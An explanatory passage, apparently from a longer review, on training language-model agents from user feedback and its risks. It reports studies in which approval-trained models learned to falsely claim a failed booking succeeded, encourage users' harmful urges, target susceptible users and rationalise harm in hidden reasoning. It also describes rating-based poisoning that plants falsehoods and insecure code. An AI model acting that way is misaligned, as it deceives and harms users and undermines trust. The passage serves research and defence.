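The judge is another language model, by default a copy of the same small Qwen model. It reads a response and what came next, then votes +1, 0 or −1. If it votes several times, the majority counts. Its instructions treat a request for changes, a rephrased question or an error message as −1, and an ambiguous follow-up as 0. A response earns +1 if the user says thanks or moves on, or if a tool runs without an error. These rules are generous enough to give +1 to a command that edits the wrong file without an error, and probably also to a failed attempt after which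 the user politely gives up.

If the next message contains a correction, the judge also writes a hint of one to three sentences. For example, if a user complains that the agent should have checked a file first, the hint would be to read the file before answering. A message like "Thanks, looks good" gets a score but no hint.

### Combining scores and hints

OpenClaw-RL adds two losses for each token:

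$$\mathcal{L} = w_{\text{score}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{score}} + w_{\text{hint}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{hint}}.$$

Both weights are 1 in the experiments. The first loss is PPO's clipped policy gradient. Because each request has only one response, the judge's score serves directly as the advantage.

The second loss resembles SDPO, the self-distillation method that uses a user's next message, because the same model with the hint in its prompt acts as the teacher. But SDPO scores only the tokens the model wrote, while OpenClaw-RL also scores the likeliest alternatives. At each position it takes the policy's four most likely tokens and gives each token $v$ the advantage

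$$A_v = w_v \times \text{clip}\big(\log \pi_{\text{hint}}(v) - \log \pi(v),\; -C,\; C\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{hint}}$ is the probability with the hint, $w_v$ is the token's share of the four tokens' total probability, and $C$ limits the size of the gap. Wang and colleagues set $C$ to 1 for personal agents. The table applies the formula to an answer's first token, using illustrative probabilities and a hint to avoid formatting.

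| Next token | Probability without the hint | Probability with it | Log gap | Gap after the limit | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold marker | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 | −1.00 | −0.60 |
| The | 0.20 | 0.47 | +0.85 | +0.85 | +0.17 |
| Sara | 0.10 | 0.30 | +1.10 | +1.00 | +0.10 |
| First | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.69 | +0.69 | +0.07 |

Training lowers the probability of the bold marker and directly raises the probability of the three plain openings. Without the limit on the gap, the push against the bold marker would be three times as strong. In a separate experiment with a tool-using maths model, Wang and colleagues left the gap unrestricted. Responses kept getting longer, and half eventually exceeded the maximum length, compared with a fifth when the gap was limited.

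In the main test with simulated users, the model learned their preferences faster when training also scored alternatives to the tokens the model had written. It needed about 31 sessions when training scored only the written token, 20 when it scored two tokens per position, and 10 when it scored four. Scoring twenty tokens gave almost no further benefit.

The judge writes three candidate hints for each correction, and the system picks the one with the highest overlap score. To calculate the score, it counts how many of the policy's four most likely tokens at each position in the response are still among the top four when the hint is in the prompt, then adds up the counts. Over 100 positions, a hint that keeps an average of 3.2 tokens scores 320, so the system picks it over one that keeps 2.1 and scores 210. This selection is meant to avoid hints that favour tokens the policy would almost never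 produce, since these lead to extreme gaps and unstable training.

With a 32-billion-parameter policy, choosing hints this way took 12.5 sessions, compared with 16.1 for choosing at random and 15.8 for training on the scores alone, so randomly chosen hints were no better than none. But the rule also favours hints that change few tokens. An irrelevant hint would change almost none and beat a useful one, so the method depends on the judge to write only relevant hints.

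### Three users, shared or separate

A larger Qwen model was used to simulate three users working with school maths problems. A student wanted homework answers without signs of AI writing, such as bold text and numbered lists. A teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted warm comments with phrases like "well done!" None of them mentioned their preference in the first message of a session. Wang and colleagues counted how many sessions it took for the agent's first response to meet the preference three times in a row.

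The table compares OpenClaw-RL with Mem0 and Cognee, two systems that leave the model's weights unchanged and store information about the user to add to later prompts. The values are averages over the three users and five trials.

| Method | Sessions needed, one model for all three users | Sessions needed, one model per user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
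| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

The headline figure of 10.3 sessions applies only when the three users share a model. When each user had their own model, changing the weights did no better on average than keeping notes. For the student it did worse, taking 19.2 sessions against 13.4 for Mem0. Training avoids the longer prompts that notes require, but eight GPUs is a lot of hardware for that benefit.

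A shared model learns sooner partly because it collects data from three people at once. It also needed less data overall, about 31 sessions across the three users compared with 45 for separate models. Wang and colleagues suggest that the three users' goals are related. The goals also never conflict. The opening messages show whether the user is doing homework, grading it or reviewing the grades, so one model can learn a different style for each job. If two teachers sent the same request but wanted opposite tones, their feedback would push the same weights in opposite directions. The experiment didn't include such a case.

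The preferences are also easy to satisfy superficially. Before training, one of the agent's comments for the teacher gave only the correct answer, 189 hours. After training, the comment was several paragraphs of praise and emojis. This counts as a success because the teacher had asked for friendliness, but a friendly comment on a wrong answer would also count as one.

### Notes or weights

Notes and training can also work together. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, had models play two simple grid games without being told the rules. After a batch of games, the model wrote notes on what it had inferred. The researchers then trained it to respond without the notes as it would have responded with them, and had it play again. The method uses only the game's text descriptions of what happened, with no reward or judge. The experiments involved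 no users, so they test learning from an environment rather than from people's reactions.

In Frozen Lake, where the player must cross a grid without falling into a hole, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model won 7.3% of games at first. It won 23.8% with its notes in the prompt, and 31.1% after training moved the notes into its weights. Training on notes from a larger model helped less, raising its win rate to 22.7%. In Sokoban, where the player pushes a box onto a target, a 4-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 7.5% to 21.4% in the first round. Training on the raw records of its games instead of notes left it at 7.8%. Scores on a general test of instruction following stayed close to their starting level.

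Some of the notes Dong and colleagues published are wrong. The Sokoban notes describe the box as an obstacle and the player's goal as reaching the target, but the player has to push the box there. The notes also include a warning against walking into walls, which may be why they helped anyway. A model that trains on its own explanations can therefore improve while learning something false.

Large models may be able to learn during use without changes to their weights. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gave agents with frozen weights an external memory of outcomes and later corrections. With this memory, Mistral Large succeeded on a single attempt 2.6 times as often as with a fixed store of documents, and Claude Sonnet 5 also improved. The stored notes still helped when researchers moved them from one model to the other, whereas a LoRA adapter works only with the model it was trained on.

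The best case for changing the weights comes from *Sleep-Time Training* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), which simulated four days of tasks for one invented person and updated the agent each night. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the scores-only version of OpenClaw-RL and the best memory method again nearly tied, at 21.8 and 20.9 out of 100. The paper's own method reached 40.8. It uses a much stronger model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to correct the agent's attempts, then replays the corrections in the simulator to check that they work. The rival methods used GPT-5.6-Luna to judge attempts or manage notes, but not to write corrected examples, so much of the gain may come from imitating a stronger model. Each night's training also took about 12 GPU-hours for a single user.

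### A year of nightly training

Ten sessions or four days are too short to show whether errors build up. Kongsilp's 127 simulated runs of nightly training, some of which lasted a year, are a better test. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters and trained only a LoRA adapter. Each night, the adapter was trained on the day's accepted attempts, or lessons, and recent ones from earlier nights. When a judge rejected a shopping attempt, the agent could usually try again, and a successful retry formed a preference pair with the rejected attempt for DPO training.

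Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the 0.6-billion-parameter model had to find and buy a product that matched a request. An attempt ended with a purchase or after 15 steps. Each morning the agent took a test, scored from 0 to 100, on 50 requests it never trained on. The first experiment compared four judges without any learning.

| Judge | What it goes by | Average score on day 14 |
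|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The benchmark's own score for the purchase | 63 |
| Stated verdict | The simulated user's intended reaction, read without error | 42 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and purchase | 27 |
| The model with the user's words | The same, plus what the user said | 23 |
| No learning | – | 14 |

No deployed agent could have either of the first two judges. The true outcome is an upper limit, and the stated verdict shows how well a judge would do if it read reactions perfectly. The stated-verdict judge accepted at most seven lessons in two weeks, all of them successes. Three of its five runs reached 54 or more, while the other two barely improved.

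Models that judged themselves learned quickly and then got worse. Those that did not read the user's words averaged 55 on day 7, not far below the 62 for runs judged by the true outcome. Their average halved over the following week. Kongsilp let five self-judging models that also read the user's words keep learning for a year. They peaked at 52 around day 6, were back at their starting level by day 14, and ended the year at 5, with three of the five at zero. A run judged by the true outcome stayed between 55 and 64. Other adapter designs, including some meant to protect earlier learning, did not prevent the decline.

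Between 17% and 47% of the self-judged lessons were failures, which probably contributed, but this share hardly predicted which self-judged runs did worst. The runs with the true-outcome judge also had no retries or DPO pairs, which may explain part of the gap.

These models learned or lost little more than the habit of completing a purchase. Before training, the agent bought something in only 19% of the test tasks and ran out of steps in the rest. After two weeks with the true-outcome judge, it bought something in 99%, but the purchases matched the requests no better than before. When a run collapsed, the agent had stopped buying. A few examples can teach or destroy such a simple habit, so the speed of these changes is weak evidence of how quickly a large model that already knows how to complete a purchase would change.

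### Reading reactions

Kongsilp used a separate reader model, rather than the agent itself, to judge the agent's attempts. The reader received only the request and the user's reaction. Its weights were frozen, so training the agent couldn't make the reader more lenient. It classified each reaction as yes, no or unclear, and the agent was trained only on attempts that got a yes.

The first version worked fairly well with simulated users who reacted plainly. Kongsilp then introduced users who sometimes gave up politely, changed the subject or answered vaguely. One shopper asked for loafers in size 6.5, but the agent bought nothing. The shopper replied "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The second version of the reader gave this exchange the top score, with 92% confidence.

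Each of the three runs that collapsed with this reader had learned from one to three such failures on the first night. They fell to between 0 and 3 points the next day and never recovered. The other two reached 55 and 57 by day 14, while the true-outcome runs averaged 62.

The third version, which first checked for a clear verdict, misclassified 1.0% of recorded give-ups and polite complaints as success, down from 15.8%. It also recognized fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. The four runs that did not collapse scored 53 to 60 on day 14, compared with 63 for the true-outcome runs. The fifth collapsed after training on a single polite give-up on the first night.

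The four good runs then fell to 36–44 by day 30 and 9–22 by day 60. Failures made up only 2% to 10% of their lessons, so misread reactions are an unlikely explanation. These runs had about two lessons a day, compared with about twenty for the true-outcome runs, but some runs with the first reader had kept their gains for two weeks on even fewer. Kongsilp leaves the cause open and proposes limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day to test whether too few lessons caused the decline.

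Across 97 shopping runs, the share of failures among the lessons had a correlation of −0.81 with the final score, which weakens to −0.61 without the true-outcome runs. Part of this correlation is circular, since an agent that has collapsed produces only failures to learn from. The first night gives cleaner evidence because every run started at about the same level. Seven of the 20 runs with a separate reader learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended at 3 points or below. Only one of the other thirteen ended below 28, and it had never accepted a lesson.

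### Users who cannot see the outcome

The shoppers knew what the agent had bought, but customers in the customer-service runs couldn't see the database where the agent changed bookings and orders. These runs used the third reader and a benchmark called τ²-bench. In one case, a customer asked to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent didn't complete the task, but the customer thought it had and thanked it warmly. The reader gave the top score, which correctly reflected the customer's reaction.

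Bayes' rule shows how such thanked failures could make up 80% of the lessons in these runs. If the agent succeeds with probability $s$, and the reader accepts a fraction $a$ of the successes and $b$ of the failures, then the share of lessons that are real successes is

$$\frac{s\,a}{s\,a + (1-s)\,b}.$$

Before any training, the reader accepted 50% of successful retail conversations and 6% of failed ones. For airline conversations, it accepted 6% of successes and 30% of failures. The untrained models completed about 13% of retail tasks and 27% of airline tasks, so by the formula, about 55% of the retail lessons would be real successes, compared with only 7% of the airline lessons. One likely reason for the difference is that the agent should refuse some airline requests. Customers have little reason to be grateful for a correct refusal, but may be delighted to get something that breaks the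 airline's rules.

After 30 days, the 1.7-billion-parameter models completed 4% of test tasks, down from 23%, and the smaller models completed 15%, down from 21%. Misplaced thanks did not cause all of this decline, since the larger models also fell to 13% when they learned from true outcomes. Nearly three-quarters of those correct lessons came from airline tasks, and the models got better at these while getting worse at the others. The customers' thanks had the clearest effect on airline tasks, where the larger models ended at 35% after learning from true outcomes and 2% after learning from the reader. There were only three runs of each kind, but their results agreed closely within each group.

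Data on customers' later behaviour might solve this problem, though a better reader would not. A customer who finds that the flights are still booked will write again or cancel them another way. Kongsilp suggests training on this behaviour, but the data arrives late and the developer would have to trace it back to the right conversation.

### Large models and many users

The sudden collapses are the result least likely to carry over to a large commercial model. Kongsilp's agents started each day with the previous night's adapter, even if it had scored zero on the morning test. Restoring the last good checkpoint would have stopped the first-night collapses. Cursor tests each checkpoint before release for this reason. An agent that trains on one person's computer needs a similar check, using tasks whose outcomes don't depend on that person's reactions.

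Pooling users also makes it much less likely that failures will make up a large share of one night's training. If 5% of accepted attempts are really failures, an agent with three lessons has a 14% chance of learning from at least one failure, which would be at least a third of its training that night. With 3,000 lessons from many users, the share of failures would almost always be between 4% and 6%. But pooling doesn't reduce the average share. If customers can't see the outcome and 80% of the lessons they supply are failures, about 80% of the pooled lessons will be failures, however many customers contribute.

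If a more capable agent completes 90% of its tasks and users thank it equally often after success and failure, 90% of its lessons will be successes. It probably won't collapse, but it can't learn from the thanks which attempts were wrong. If the reader instead accepted airline conversations at the rates Kongsilp measured, only 64% of the lessons would be successes, even though the agent still completes 90% of its tasks. Capability alone therefore doesn't protect an agent whose users thank it more often after failures. A larger reader can also mistake politeness for approval. The 32-billion-parameter model that labelled training data for Kongsilp's third reader mistook half of the politely unhappy messages and half of the sarcastic ones for approval, although it had written those messages itself.

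A more promising approach is to let the judge inspect the work as well as the user's reaction. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents that produce files, such as spreadsheets and research results. A simulated user scores and comments on one finished attempt. The system then restores a saved copy of the workspace and has the agent try the task seven more times without involving the user. A frozen copy of the original model writes a list of criteria based on the task, the first attempt and the user's feedback, then scores the new attempts against it. The system rewards attempts that score above the group's average. The repeated attempts also address a limit of live training at Cursor, where the model gets only one attempt at each user's task.

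On new research tasks, a small Gemma model improved from 21.3 to 41.2 points with this method, compared with 37.0 when it learned only from the attempt the user had scored. On office tasks it improved from 40.2 to 46.8, but a method that stored successful examples without changing the weights reached 45.6. Tan and colleagues also made up to 80% of the feedback misleading. After 20 training steps, the model still did better than before training, which suggests that a judge with access to the work can handle a lot of bad feedback. Twenty steps may be too few to reveal problems, though, since Kongsilp's models also looked healthy at first. The method also needs tasks that the agent can safely repeat, such as work on files that a developer can copy, which rules out dealing with real customers or sending real emails.

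Personal preferences are harder to pool across users than corrections. The three users of OpenClaw-RL could share weights because their requests showed which style each of them wanted. With thousands of users, the model needs another way to tell them apart. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (Hwang, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) does this with written guesses about each user's preferences, which the system revises as evidence arrives and gives the model during both training and use. A developer could then train the shared weights on everyone's interactions while keeping each person's preferences in notes that the person can read, correct or delete.

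## Models that exploit users, and users who exploit models

Customers in Kongsilp's simulations thanked an agent for work it had failed to do, though the agent hadn't necessarily tricked them. Training on such thanks reinforces whatever behavior produces them, and falsely reporting success would produce them reliably. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), published about five months before the sycophantic GPT-4o update, found that models trained on approval in simulations learned to lie to users and encourage their worst impulses. Users can also exploit this training by rating falsehoods highly, and Meta had to deal with hostile users when it trained a public chatbot on user feedback in 2022 and 2023.

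### Training on approval in four settings

Williams and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that already had safety training and rarely behaved badly. In each round, the latest model talked to users simulated by another language model. The researchers then turned especially good and especially bad ratings into thumbs up and thumbs down, and trained the model on them before the next round.

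They used Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which, unlike DPO, doesn't need pairs of responses. If $f$ is 1 for a thumbs up and −1 for a thumbs down, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = 1 - \sigma\big(f\beta\,[\log \rho(y) - z]\big).$$

Here $\rho(y)$ is the same probability ratio as in DPO, and the baseline $z$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Training pushes the log ratio of a liked response above this baseline and the log ratio of a disliked response below it.

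| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Wants support for a harmful urge, such as drug use | To encourage the urge |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
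| Politics | Reveals an opinion while asking a question | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. KTO can only reinforce responses that the model produces, so the training must have built on small lapses in a mostly well-behaved model. Williams and colleagues got similar results with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

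### Changing the judge

A rating depends on the response and on the user's state of mind, meaning what they believe, want and have decided to do. The response comes first, so it can change that state. If $s(y)$ is the user's state after reading response $y$, the reward is

$$R(y) = r\big(y,\, s(y)\big).$$

Training reinforces whatever responses raise $R$. These may serve the user better or put the user in a frame of mind to give a higher rating.

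Suppose users who decide against smoking later rate the conversation 6 out of 10, while those who start rate it 8. If 10% of users start after frank advice, its average rating is 6.2. If 60% start after advice that leaves out the risks, its average is 7.2. Training therefore favours leaving out the risks, although users never asked the model to hide anything. Williams and colleagues created this incentive by having simulated users enjoy the harmful action, and they concede that this setting is unrealistic.

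The booking setting needs no such assumption. The user can't see the tool's error, so a false confirmation looks the same as a real one. But the tool always failed, so the model could never earn approval by completing the booking. If the tool had usually worked, honest service would have earned approval most of the time, and the model would have had an incentive to lie only when the tool failed.

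### When few users are susceptible

Many people who seek help with drug use would object to a chatbot that encouraged it. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy setting so that only some users rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users did, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged their harmful urges, while giving the others appropriate advice. The model also did this when the background information didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible.

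The exact solution for KL-penalised training helps explain why such a small group is enough. It sets the probabilities of replies to each prompt $x$ separately, regardless of how often $x$ occurs. Suppose the reference model encourages a harmful urge in 1% of its replies. Susceptible users score encouragement 1 point above sound advice, and everyone else scores it 1 point below. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy encourages susceptible users 99.6% of the time and practically never encourages anyone else. If the model couldn't tell the groups apart, encouragement would score 0.96 points below sound advice on average, and the best policy would almost never use it.

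The information a model uses to personalise its responses also lets it target individual users. Paid raters are harder to target because the model usually has no information about who will rate a response, so a trick earns reward only if it works on the average rater.

Targeted behaviour is also hard to find by testing. Williams and colleagues ran public tests for sycophancy and toxicity on the model trained with 2% susceptible users, and its scores were no different from the original model's. Those tests don't contain the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

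### Mitigations that partly failed

Mixing standard safety data into every round did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. But it did improve the model's scores on the public tests, which could mislead a developer into thinking the problem had gone away.

Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training worked better. Williams and colleagues tried several versions, including one that used the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about the ticket, but the model then learned to discourage users from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter didn't flag this as harmful. In the therapy and politics settings, GPT-4o-mini could identify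 most of the final model's harmful replies, but the model had learned to produce them from borderline conversations that passed the filter.

Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable check either. When the researchers had a trained model reason privately before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

### Evidence from real people

Williams and colleagues did not test with real users, because repeatedly deploying such models would be expensive and might be unethical. For evidence from humans, they cited *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which reported that preference training made models more convincing but not more accurate.

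That evidence now looks weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (who also co-led the work on targeted manipulation) examined the study's code. In the reading task, the code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward model was never given the story. Training could therefore teach the policy to sound right but gave it little chance to learn to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in one experiment and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human tests.

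Chandna and colleagues also found that the programming task limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. This could also explain why evaluators found the trained model's programs harder to check. The researchers still accept that training on user feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they question how much this happens in ordinary training with paid raters.

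*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence from a shopping experiment. The researchers trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 shopping assistant with simulated customers, who had to ask about the products' features because they couldn't see them. One version learned from preferences expressed straight after the conversation, and the other from preferences expressed after the customer had found out whether the purchase met their needs. The researchers then recruited 200 people to try the assistants in invented shopping scenarios.

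| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' rating straight after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants liked the two assistants about equally until they learned what they had bought, so an A/B test using immediate ratings would have missed the difference. In one published example, a model trained on immediate feedback falsely claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer required. Participants chose from a few set questions and weren't spending their own money, so the effect might be larger or smaller in a real shop. Even so, the experiment shows that training on simulated approval can produce a model that misleads real people.

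Evidence from actual use is less direct. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a language model to classify more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example by confirming a theory of persecution or scripting messages to a partner. All three kinds of conversation received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

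The pattern changed when a conversation contained signs that the harm had occurred. Approval was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that didn't reflect their values, which many said they regretted. It was still above average when users had adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

These ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. The study shows that a developer who trained on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would often reward such conversations, but it doesn't show that Claude learned the behaviour from ratings. In a separate test on 360 invented prompts, a conventional Anthropic reward model neither encouraged nor discouraged the behaviour much.

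Sharma and colleagues also examined 1.5 million ordinary conversations and found signs of severe vulnerability, such as a personal crisis, in about one in 300. That is well below the 2% in the manipulation experiment, and vulnerable people won't necessarily reward harmful advice. But with hundreds of millions of users, a group of that size would still supply plenty of training examples.

### BlenderBot and its hostile users

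Meta had earlier faced the opposite problem of users who deliberately behaved badly. In August 2022 it put BlenderBot 3, a 175-billion-parameter chatbot, on a public website for adults in the United States. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (*BlenderBot 3*, 2022) planned to retrain the chatbot on users' conversations in large batches rather than update it live. They were aware of the risk because Microsoft's earlier chatbot, Tay, had attracted adversarial users.

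Users could give any message a thumbs up or down, and could mark a thumbs-down message as off topic, nonsensical, inappropriate or bad for another reason. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. They counted a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, a somewhat arbitrary threshold that 60,128 conversations (26%) met. A small trial advertised before the launch had drawn much less hostility, so publicity probably affected who turned up.

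Users in adversarial conversations still usually rated replies honestly. Crowdworkers judged 81% of the liked replies in these conversations to be good, compared with 92% in other conversations. Honest disagreement also added a lot of noise, since crowdworkers approved of 53% of the replies that users had marked as nonsensical.

### Finding unreliable raters

Meta's method for finding bad raters came from Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They divided the rated examples into several parts. For each part, they trained a classifier on the others and compared its predictions with the users' labels. They could then remove individual labels that disagreed with the predictions, all the labels from users whose labels disagreed too often, or both.

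It helps to judge users by their whole record because one disagreement with the classifier is weak evidence that a user is hostile. Suppose honest users disagree with the classifier 20% of the time and hostile users 70% of the time. Removing every disputed label would lose a fifth of the honest data and keep 30% of the hostile data. If every user had rated ten messages, removing those with five or more disagreements would remove 95% of hostile users and only 3% of honest ones.

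Ju and colleagues tested the filters on crowdworkers' labels of safe and unsafe messages, with half the users made artificially hostile. The table gives the error rate of a safety classifier trained on the filtered data.

| What the filter removes | All users honest | Half reverse most labels | Half send only unsafe messages and call them safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Disputed labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
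| Suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Exactly the hostile data | – | 8% | 5% |

Removing both worked best against users who reversed labels, though it slightly increased errors when all users were honest. All three filters made results worse when hostile users sent only disguised unsafe messages and marked them as safe. The data then had no correctly labelled examples of disguised unsafe messages, so the classifier could not reliably identify the false labels.

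### What BlenderBot 3x gained

Filtering BlenderBot's real user ratings to remove users who often disagreed with the classifier raised the reward model's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. Training the reward model on crowdworkers' labels instead gave 88.8%, with about a quarter as many labels. Combining those labels with the filtered user ratings gave 89.2%.

Xu and colleagues then used the reward model and a safety classifier to label BlenderBot's replies as good or bad. They trained the chatbot to imitate the good replies and to make each token of the bad ones less likely than an alternative. They also discarded liked examples from users who had sent unsafe messages. They did this for three rounds, adding the model's new replies each time. Crowdworkers rated 94.4% of the new version's replies as good, up from 85.3%. On the public website, the share of replies with a thumbs up rose from 2.1%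 to 3.5% with the new version, BlenderBot 3x, and the share with a thumbs down fell from 1.6% to 1.4%. These gains reflect the whole process, including the paid labels, so they don't show how much the filtering contributed.

The reward model did not make the chatbot safer, although it had partly learned to reward safety. In a smaller version of the chatbot, the share of safe replies in the most hostile conversations fell from 64% to 60%. Xu and colleagues suggest that other qualities outweighed safety in the reward and that users had liked some unsafe replies.

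They then added training examples aimed only at safety. Penalising unsafe replies made the chatbot incoherent, because it learned what to avoid but not what to write instead. Teaching it a single stock reply that changed the subject made 99% of its replies safe, but it used that reply so often that its approval rate from the reward model fell from 90% to 40%. The best approach varied the wording of the stock replies and penalised them in harmless conversations, which kept more than 99% of replies safe without lowering the approval rate. The safety figures come from the same classifier that had picked out unsafe replies for training, so they may be too high.

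### Planting falsehoods through ratings

BlenderBot's hostile users were mostly just being rude, but a determined attacker might try to teach a model something specific. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who could only write prompts and rate the model's replies, as any user can. They mixed the attacker's ratings with ordinary preference data and trained 7-billion-parameter models with KTO.

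In the main experiments, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker. On multiple-choice questions, the model's preference for a false claim about an invented animal rose from 5% to 65%, and its preference for false financial news rose from 34% to 81%. When it wrote code, 60% of its solutions contained a security flaw that the attacker had promoted. Its score on a short general-knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer relying on such a test would have missed the attack.

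The model was much less likely to repeat planted facts in open-ended answers, which in most experiments reverted to what it had learned before the attack. In a preliminary test where 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were hostile, it produced the falsehood 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen something a model already does, such as writing a familiar kind of insecure code, than to replace facts it has learned. The attack was also far weaker with DPO, at 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% in open-ended answers.

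Adding more ordinary data didn't weaken the attack much. With 100 hostile examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time, up from 34% before training. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of hostile examples, not their share. Ordinary ratings mostly concern other subjects, so they don't push the model away from the planted claim. For much the same reason, approval from 98% of users didn't protect the susceptible 2% in the manipulation experiment.

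### What the defences cost

Hillel and colleagues tested no defences, but their results suggest limiting how many ratings count from each account. If 100 hostile ratings are enough and each account counts for at most five, an attacker needs 20 accounts, so the developer also has to make fake accounts hard to open. A cap also discards honest ratings. If 1,000 users give two ratings each and 50 enthusiasts give 40 each, a cap of five removes 44% of the ratings, but it prevents the enthusiasts from setting the model's tone for everyone.

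Detecting unreliable raters loses less data, but it requires several ratings from each person. It also treats disagreement with the majority as a sign of bad faith. If most users like flattery, a user who consistently votes down flattering answers will look like a troll, and the filter may remove one of the few people whose ratings would have corrected the model. The developer could reduce this risk by comparing users with trained annotators instead of with each other, but would have to pay for the annotations.

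A separate safety reward can penalise harm even when users approve of it, but it needs its own labels and can make a model evasive, as BlenderBot's stock replies showed. It also covers only the harms its designers anticipated. The filter in the booking experiment penalised lies but missed the subtler discouragement. Developers can make the reward more specific. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) cites earlier work that used rewards designed to reduce deception. The paper also covers distorted and coercive persuasion, which a test for false statements could miss.

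These three defences do little about sincere users who approve of a bad answer because they don't yet know how it will turn out. Asking them later addresses that problem, but the developer has to wait, and many users won't reply. Liang and colleagues avoid the wait by having a language model simulate the outcome before the evaluator gives feedback. They argue that the simulation needn't be perfectly accurate as long as it doesn't depend on what the assistant told the user, because the assistant then gains nothing by raising false hopes. But each training example needs an extra simulation, and outcomes that unfold over many steps, such as those of medical or career advice, are much harder to simulate than whether a television has the right resolution.

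Later feedback also helps only if the user learns the truth. In the Claude data, it would probably have caught many of the messages people regretted sending, but it would have missed many of the false beliefs because most users who had acted on those beliefs still held them.

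## What controlled comparisons with one-off fine-tuning show

A loop that learns from users usually differs from one-off fine-tuning in three ways. It trains by RL instead of imitation, it uses fresh responses instead of a fixed dataset, and users judge the responses instead of paid raters or experts. A developer can make any one of these changes without the others. Cursor's A/B test of Composer compared whole versions of the model, so it can't show which change helped. Controlled experiments, none of which involved users, have mostly examined the first two differences on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as maths problems.

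### Forgetting

Training a model on a new task can damage abilities it already had, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much forgetting SFT and RL cause. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on maths, chemistry questions or tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. For SFT, DeepSeek R1 wrote the maths answers and GPT-4o the chemistry answers. For RL, the model answered the same prompts itself and earned a reward only for success, with no KL penalty.

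The learning rate and other settings affect both learning and forgetting, so the researchers trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the older benchmarks hardly changed with RL but fell substantially with SFT, especially in maths. SFT on the chemistry questions showed the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

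Shenfeld and colleagues could predict forgetting from the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task's prompts. In a small image classifier, which they could train hundreds of times, this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the change in the weights explained at most 58%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

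An example shows why RL tends to keep a model close to where it started. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. If it learns only from its own correct answers, it ends up using A 75% of the time and B 25%, at a KL distance of $\log 2.5 \approx 0.92$ from the original model. If it imitates a teacher that always uses B, the distance is $\log 10 \approx 2.3$. Both models are now always right, but the second no longer uses A, which was originally its more common method. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that filtering a model's own answers gives the closest distribution that is always correct, and that the policy gradient, under idealised conditions, converges to the closest correct policy.

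They also separated the effect of RL from the effect of fresh data by training on the chemistry questions with four methods. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a policy-gradient method that compares several responses to the same prompt, and SimPO is similar to DPO.

| | Learns only from correct responses | Also learns from incorrect ones |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh responses from the model itself | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
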